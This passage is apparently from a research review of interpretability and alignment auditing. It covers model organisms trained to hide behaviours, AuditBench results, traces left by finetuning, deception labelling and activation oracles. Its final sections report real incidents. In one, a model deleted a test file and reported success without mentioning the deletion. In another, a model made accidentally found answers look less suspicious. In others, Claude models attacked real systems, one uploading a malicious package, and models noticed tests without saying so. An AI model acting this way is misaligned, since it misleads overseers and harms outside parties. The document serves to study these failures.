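| Planted circuits | 16 InterpBench networks (Gupta and colleagues) | ACDC, EAP with integrated gradients and connection-level subnetwork probing are close; plain EAP is last |
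| Planted circuits | 16 networks, mostly from InterpBench (Tan and colleagues) | ACDC, EAP with integrated gradients, plain EAP, subnetwork probing |
| Planted circuit | One IOI network (Mueller and colleagues) | EAP with integrated gradients (activations) is first; exact edge patching is last |
| Experts' circuit | IOI in GPT-2 small, preserving the model's outputs (Conmy and colleagues) | ACDC, subnetwork probing, head importance scoring |
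| Experts' circuit | The same, maximising task performance | Head importance scoring, subnetwork probing, ACDC |
| Intervention | IOI in GPT-2 small (Mueller and colleagues) | Exact edge patching is first; information flow routes are last |
| Intervention | IOI in Qwen-2.5 (Mueller and colleagues) | EAP with integrated gradients (activations) is first; exact edge patching is second to last |
| Intervention | Variables in language models (Mueller and colleagues) | Alignment search, neurons, SAE entries |
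| Constructed data | SynthSAEBench (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso) | Matryoshka is first of five |
| Constructed data | SynthSAEBench (Korznikov and colleagues) | TopK is first; Matryoshka is last of four |
| Game positions | Board games | No significant difference between five designs |
| Human labels | Probing on Gemma-2-2B | Matryoshka above standard SAEs |

Only a few of these differences can be traced to how somebody made the key or the test. The clearest case is the compiled circuits, where Miller and colleagues kept the network but changed which connections counted as correct, and three methods that had all fallen short then scored perfectly. The results for the three versions of EAP are further evidence, since the version that shares the test's replacement values wins every time. ACDC's lower score on the experts' IOI circuit when it used zeros instead of the experts' kind of replacement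 is weaker evidence.

Other reversals happened while the source of ground truth stayed the same. Plain EAP was last in one set of planted networks and close to the top in another, perhaps because gradients were small in the first. ACDC went from first to last on the experts' IOI circuit when its objective changed. Exact edge patching fell from first to second-to-last between two language models. Those models differ in size, design and training data, so nobody can say which difference mattered. The two results for Matryoshka SAEs on SynthSAEBench must come from how the teams trained, compared and measured the SAEs. For board games, the lack of a difference could be due to the labels, the small networks, or too little data to detect one.

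Calculating CMD on the planted network would separate some of these causes. Mueller and colleagues scored methods on that network only by AUROC, and on the language models only by intervention. Adding CMD would change only the source of ground truth, keeping the methods, the task and the weights fixed.

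## What tests on deliberately misaligned models show about safety

Most of the methods ranked so far explain how a model does a harmless task. Safety researchers also want to know whether a model is hiding an aim from its developers. To score a method on that question, they would need some models confirmed to have hidden aims and some confirmed to have none, and nobody has either. So they make the first kind by training a model to behave in some unwanted way, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, and test whether a method reveals the behaviour. They call such a model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study instead of people.

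The ground truth in these tests is a description of the behaviour the model was trained to have. Unlike the ground truth for a planted circuit, it doesn't list components, so it can confirm that an investigator found the behaviour but not that they correctly explained how the model produces it.

Researchers have strong reasons to test their methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. Without them, researchers would first try their methods on a deceptive model when they already depended on the result. A model organism can be a full-sized chat model, and investigators can study it without knowing which behaviour was trained in. Researchers can also train in the same behaviour in several ways and see which ones make a method fail. Failures should be informative too, because a method that misses a behaviour trained in on purpose seems unlikely to find one that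 arose by accident.

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in 2025. They trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a chat model's answers during training, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. SAEs were among their tools, and inspecting the active features helped teams find it.

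This test showed that people can sometimes find a hidden objective without being told where to look. But it involved only one model and four teams. Three of the teams succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The same teams also can't repeat the test, because they now know the answer.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with a language model agent, which can repeat an investigation as often as needed. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in most conversations, while others, such as giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, need a particular context.

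They installed each behaviour in two ways, either by training on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or by training on 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which the assistant had shown it.

The resulting models often confessed when asked. To prevent this, the researchers collected prompts that produced confessions and had another model rewrite the answers without revealing the behaviour. They then trained each model either to imitate the rewritten answers or, with a method called KTO, to prefer them to the original confessions. They had installed each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, by training on documents or on demonstrations, so the two ways of discouraging confession brought the total to 56 models. KTO suppressed confessions better than imitation did, and models trained on documents still confessed more than those trained on demonstrations.

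The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could chat with the target and use one additional tool, then made ten guesses about the target's hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess matched that behaviour. With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts, without looking inside the target model. One had the target continue raw text outside the chat format (58.0%), another had it write the user's next message (53.2%), and a third supplied the first words of its answer (51.6%). Without the second model, the three techniques did no better than chat.

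Five tools used the target's activations. Two steered the model, one of them towards honesty. The others were SAEs, the logit lens (which translates activations in a middle layer into the words they would predict) and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). The table shows how much these tools changed the success rate on average, in percentage points.

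| Behaviour installed with | Imitating rewritten answers | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Demonstrations | about 0 | −3.8 |

A researcher who had built only the models in the top left cell would have concluded that examining a model's internals helps, but the results in the other three cells don't support that conclusion.

A tool can still make a large difference to one behaviour. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With one of these models, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs using chat alone, eight using SAEs and 14 using activation oracles. It succeeded in 15 with each of two other tools, both based on prompting.

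The scores also depend on the agent's skill. On a model that cheats by hard-coding the answers to programming tests, the SAE showed features for competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. Honesty steering, by contrast, made models confess to faults they didn't have, and success fell to 22.3%.

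Such false alarms don't lower the score, even if an agent makes nine wrong guesses before a right one. All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a normal model. The answer key is also incomplete, because Llama had quirks before the training. An agent that reported one of those would be right about the model but get no credit.

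### The behaviour or its installation

The most successful tool reached 86.6% on models trained first on 40,000 documents about their own behaviour and then on rewritten answers. It works by making the model write text outside a conversation, so it may have recovered those training documents. A model with a naturally acquired fault wouldn't have been trained on such documents.

The agent rarely found the models' favouritism towards Anthropic staff by chatting with them, and no tool that used activations helped. When the agent made the models write user messages, they wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that the models were revealing what they had been trained on.

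Activations can contain similar traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 organisms with the models they came from. They ran both versions on 10,000 pieces of web text unrelated to the trained behaviour and averaged the difference in activations, h, at each of the first five tokens:

```
δⱼ = average over texts of ( hⱼ(organism) − hⱼ(original) ),   j = 1, ..., 5
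```

Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words translated from δ were relevant to the training data, depending on the model and the type of organism. For an organism trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary". If training had affected only the relevant topic, δ should have contained little about it. Adding δ to the activations also changed answers to unrelated questions. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model trained to love cats wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

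An agent based on GPT-5 received the results from the activation differences and could send five prompts. It identified at least the general subject of the training for 91% of model organisms. Without the activation differences, it did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues suspected that the trace came from overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its error by always shifting its predictions slightly toward baking. To test this, they replaced only the part of each activation that lies along δ with the corresponding part from the original model. For example, if δ points along the first of two dimensions, the organism's activation is (5, 2), and the original's is (1, 3), then the edited activation is (1, 2). All three models they tested became worse at predicting the training data. Two became better at predicting ordinary web text, as one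 would expect if the trace were a side effect of narrow training. Nearly any replacement disrupted the third, so its result for web text is unclear.

Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace, so an unwanted aim that developed during such training might be much harder to find than one installed by narrow training.

This doesn't explain all successes with organisms. Minder and colleagues compared each organism with the model it was trained from, while the tools in AuditBench examined only the organism. The trace can also be useful evidence. If someone secretly trained a model on a narrow dataset to favour a political party, an auditor would want to find this sort of trace. It is a poor guide only to aims that don't come from such narrow training.

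### Same behaviour, different recipe

A behaviour might also be easier to find because a model shows it more often. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 61 small models in groups, so that models in the same group showed their quirk at similar rates. One group stated false facts about cakes as true, another favoured Italian food, and a third brought up submarines whenever the subject was military.

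They used seven training recipes. The most realistic reproduced a stage of the model's original training called direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers altered some pairs to favour the quirk, so the model learned it along with everything else. They also trained 96 "student" models of a different type on the finished organisms' answers. The table shows how often an activation oracle's answers led an investigator to the quirk.

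| How the models acquired the quirk | Success |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average | 41.1% |
| Direct training, quirk mixed into original DPO stage | 10.8% |
| From a teacher, average | 16.3% |
| From a teacher trained with DPO after its original training | 6.0% |

The models showed the quirks at similar rates, so these differences must mostly come from how the models learned them. Repeating the training on the cake facts with the data in a different order changed little, so chance is not a good explanation either. The ranking of recipes changed from one quirk to another, and sometimes between the two base models, so no recipe can serve as the standard hard case. SAEs gave so little useful signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

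Model organisms that are harder to interpret are not necessarily more realistic. Learning a quirk during the original DPO stage resembles how a real fault might develop, but the student models are mainly useful because they take few resources to make and are hard to interpret. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the students lack the unnatural style of the data their teachers learned from, but nobody knows whether an aim that arose naturally would be as hard to interpret as a student's quirk. The models are also small, and a liking for Italian food is much simpler than a plan to mislead developers.

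Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that training can also damage an organism. Two of the cake models showed the quirk equally often, but one of them repeated itself in ordinary conversation. They propose three criteria for a valid organism:

- It shows the behaviour when the trigger is present and not when it is absent.
- It keeps the original model's knowledge and ability to hold a conversation.
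- Its written reasoning and activations look like the original's on unrelated prompts.

They applied these criteria to 80 models from *Pando*, a benchmark built on known decision trees. The released models scored 86% as high as the original model on conversation but only 47% as high on natural reasoning. Retraining them with DPO recovered much of the lost performance on both. The logit lens also improved most on the models whose knowledge and conversation had improved most. Across 19 organisms from Szablewski and colleagues, the logit lens's success had a rank correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge.

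These results weaken the argument that a method that fails on a model organism will also fail on a model that became misaligned naturally. If damage makes a model harder to interpret, the method may have failed because of the damage. Narrow training can make a test too easy by leaving a trace or too hard by damaging the model, and we can't tell from a single success rate which happened.

In their own suite, Wang and colleagues trained models to make biased medical decisions, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. The criteria again predicted what tools could find, but the direction differed between biases. Among models with the racial bias, a relative of the logit lens found more of the bias in those with better medical accuracy (correlation 0.49). Among models with a gender bias, it found less in those that were better at conversation (−0.40). The criteria can help identify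 a broken organism, but they don't provide a way to correct a method's score.

The criterion for activations could also make a benchmark circular. Under this criterion, an organism counts as natural if the word-translation method of Minder and colleagues finds nothing relevant in δ, so a benchmark that kept only such organisms would be biased against that method and similar ones. All the measures of naturalness also depend on the assumption that a model with a real hidden aim would resemble the model it came from, which may be false after long training. Wang and colleagues warn that people could optimise for their criteria without making organisms more realistic.

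The three teams disagree about the simplest remedy, which is to mix unrelated text into the training data. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much as possible. In their tests, one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones greatly reduced the trace, although one model then learned the false facts less well. Szablewski and colleagues mixed unrelated and relevant text equally and compared eight pairs of models. The activation oracle did substantially worse on two, better on two and about the same on four. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data without another reason, because it changed the style of their models' reasoning in all six comparisons. One dataset made bullet-point lists far more common.

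These results are easier to reconcile than the recommendations. The medical models had almost no trace in their activations to begin with, so mixing in other data could only do harm. It makes sense to check for a trace first and mix only if there is one.

Wang and colleagues prefer to train with DPO and then average the weights with those of the original model:

```
new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights
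```

At q = 0.8, one model kept its age bias at full strength, but at q = 0.6 the bias fell below the threshold. Szablewski and colleagues instead recommend testing every method on organisms from several recipes, including student models, and reporting how often each organism shows its behaviour. The two proposals are compatible. Since nobody knows which recipe comes closest to a natural fault, a method that works across several deserves more trust than one that works only on the best-made organism.

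### When a false statement is a lie

Better training doesn't help if the label is wrong. It is easy to verify that a model mentions submarines, but harder to verify that it deceives its developers, because that depends on what the model believes and wants. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which it defines as systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something.

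Research on animals distinguishes misleading behavior that is instinctive or learned from behavior intended to change another's beliefs. An opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs to change what the other player believes, and would act differently if that player had seen the cards. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum, so a detector that catches it may not catch a model that is trying to change someone's beliefs.

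Role-play makes it even harder to label a response as deceptive. One widely used dataset casts the model as a secret service agent concealing a security breach, and the president asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered yes, but it also described its own ramrod-straight posture, as a novel might. When asked who would probably write prompts like those in the dataset, it very often suggested an AI researcher. If the model is treating the exchange as fiction for a researcher, it may not be trying to deceive anyone.

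A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, Gemini kept saying it was Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. Calling that answer a lie assumes Gemini still believed it was Gemini. The table lists what each label requires.

| Label | What has to be shown |
|---|---|
| False statement | The statement is untrue |
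| Known falsehood | The model believes otherwise in this context, not just in another one |
| Instructed lie | The model knows the statement is false and makes it because the prompt asks for it |
| Strategic deception | The model makes the statement because of what it will lead someone to believe |

To tell the last two apart, researchers can change what the listener knows, or what the model stands to gain, and check whether the answer changes. A single transcript is rarely enough to tell. In one test, a user asked for a single-letter answer and said that a correct one would help build a biological weapon. Google's Gemma 3 chose a wrong letter, which looks like deception, but then added that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan.

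Researchers who deliberately train a model to be misaligned (a "model organism") still can't assume they know what it believes. Training it on documents that state a false fact doesn't guarantee that it believes the fact, so they have to check, as they would with any other model. Training it to lie may only teach it to give false answers automatically. If they also train it never to admit the truth, they lose one of their main ways of finding out what it believes.

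When a model writes out a plan to deceive, its written reasoning can provide good labels. But a detector tested only on such cases may be detecting the words in the plan rather than the deception. Behaviour outside the laboratory is more realistic, though it usually has more possible explanations.

Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple lies may also work on strategic ones. But they argue that nobody could confirm this without some reliable examples of strategic deception, and that a developer would want confirmation before delaying a release because a detector raised an alarm. They suggest that agents might provide such examples, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. However, they warn that deception by agents is often just as hard to label, and that current models may not deceive strategically when acting as agents.

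### Describing activations without reading them

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) showed that tools that describe activations in ordinary language can pass common tests without using the activations at all. Such tools seem well suited to this problem because they might report what a model believes.

In one standard test, the target model reads a text that mentions a country, such as the United States. A second model receives the target's activations and has to name the country's currency. Li and colleagues gave the second model the text instead. Across six kinds of question, Llama 3 was right 64% of the time with the text alone. A tool trained to read activations also scored 64%, and one that needs no training scored 38%. The tools may have been recovering the text from the activations and then answering from their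 own knowledge.

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues trained the target on biographies of invented people. When the facts matched stereotypes about the names, the trained tool identified a person's country 72% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people. When the names and facts were pure fantasy, both tools scored zero on every question, although the target had learned the answers.

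The zeros may exaggerate the tools' failure, because the activations they received may not have contained the answers in a readable form. In a similar experiment, a simple probe trained on the activations was right only 18–38% of the time, with at most ten possible answers per question.

The reverse experiment is more convincing. Li and colleagues taught the fantasy facts to the describing model but not the target. A faithful description of the target's activations couldn't have contained those facts, but the trained tool gave the "right" answer 12–45% of the time. Some of these were presumably lucky guesses from a short list, but even the guesses came from the describing model's knowledge.

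They suggest testing with facts that only the target has learned, or with inputs to which the two models would respond differently. Organisms with a secret word come close to this. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) used models trained on a word that never appears in their outputs, so an oracle can't copy it from the text. They wanted to know when to trust an oracle's answers, which come with no measure of confidence. For free-text answers, the best guide was how often the oracle gave the same answer in twenty attempts. But this test also depends on fine-tuning, and Minder and colleagues found readable traces in the same type of organism.

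Researchers have since begun to measure these faults and try to reduce them. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, list invented details, vagueness and recovery of the input text among the difficulties and provide tests for them. Their changes to the training made oracles much more convenient to use but only marginally more capable. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) offers a standard way to compare such descriptions across models and training methods, including how much of their content is invented.

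### Finding nothing

How reassuring it is when an audit finds no hidden behaviour in a new model depends on how often the audit detects behaviours that exist. AuditBench reports very different success rates. The best tool succeeded in 58% of runs overall, while the average over all tools was 22% on the hardest models, which were trained on demonstrations and then with KTO.

If one model in ten has a hidden behaviour, and the audit never raises a false alarm, then

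```
chance of a hidden behaviour after a clean audit = 0.1 × (1 − s) / ( 0.1 × (1 − s) + 0.9 )
```

where s is the share of hidden behaviours that the audit finds. With s = 0.58, a clean audit lowers the chance from 10% to about 4.5%. With s = 0.22, it lowers it only to 8%. For a natural hidden aim, nobody knows s. Repeating the audit helps only if the repeats miss different things. Extra runs with a tool that reads traces of narrow training won't find an aim that left no such trace.

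*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) makes the related point that an audit can overstate how often a model behaves well when it adds newly found failures to those already known. If a model behaved well in C cases and failed unnoticed in U, with no other failures, its true rate of good behaviour is C/(C + U). An audit that finds a share p of the unnoticed failures reports C/(C + pU), which is never lower. With 90 good cases, ten unnoticed failures and an audit that finds half of them, the reported rate is 90/95, or 94.7%, while the true rate is 90%. An audit that estimates the rate from a sample can also understate it, for example if it samples the hardest cases.

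If models get better at evading audits, the reported detection rate can stay level while the true rate falls. A developer who compared only audit results would miss the decline.

### Misbehaviour that nobody planted

In 2026, Anthropic applied several of these tools to misbehaviour that no one had trained in. Its April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a published report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a case in which the model came across the answers to a task by accident and then made its own result look less suspiciously exact. SAE features related to manipulation and to avoiding suspicion were active as it did so. But the model had also written about how to avoid suspicion, so in this case the features matched its text and revealed nothing new.

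In another case, the model had to make five failing tests pass without changing any test files. Its solution broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success on the five without mentioning the deletion. It never wrote about being graded, but a tool that describes activations produced phrases such as "grading will check this". A detector of known falsehoods might have missed this, because the model's report was true.

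The tools gave conflicting evidence about whether the model was aware of a grader. The descriptions often mentioned grading, but the SAE had no active feature for such awareness, although it did have one for knowingly breaking rules. Anthropic trusted the descriptions because they mentioned grading so often, and suspected that the SAE was too small. That is reasonable, because the lack of an active feature is only weak evidence that the model was unaware. But the model had been told in its instructions that most of its reward depended on the tests. Given the results of Li and colleagues, it would help to know how often a model that saw only the text would also mention grading. Anthropic didn't test whether awareness of a grader affected the model's behavior.

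In the system card's simulated safety tests, the same description tool indicated that the model sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it. Overall, 7.6% of the model's turns showed some awareness of being tested, mostly unspoken. A probe for the same awareness agreed only weakly with the tool. In an earlier version of the model, Anthropic suppressed directions related to being tested. This led to moderately more misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse. Suppressing unrelated directions had smaller effects or no clear effect. This intervention is better evidence than the descriptions alone that such representations influence behaviour, though it doesn't confirm any particular description.

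Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four later, more serious cases in which Claude models attacked real systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but the test environment was connected by mistake. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed, while repeatedly stating that everything was simulated.

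In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. In September, it withdrew this claim and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims from the models' statements alone. The most informative evidence came from the kind of experiment Smith and colleagues recommend. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An analysis of its activations "weakly suggested" that some of its statements were inconsistent with its internal state or overstated its confidence.

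Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. The first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

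These cases are valuable because they arose naturally and the harmful actions are beyond dispute, but they don't provide ground truth about hidden aims. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to hide evidence, and nobody can look up what Mythos 5 believed about the simulation. The analysts also knew what the model had done before they examined its activations, which made their task much easier than discovering the behavior from the activations.

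A harder test would be to give investigators Mythos 5 without telling them about the incident and see whether they discover its recklessness. The investigators would have to be people, or models trained before September 2026, because Anthropic has published the full transcript and later models may have been trained on it.
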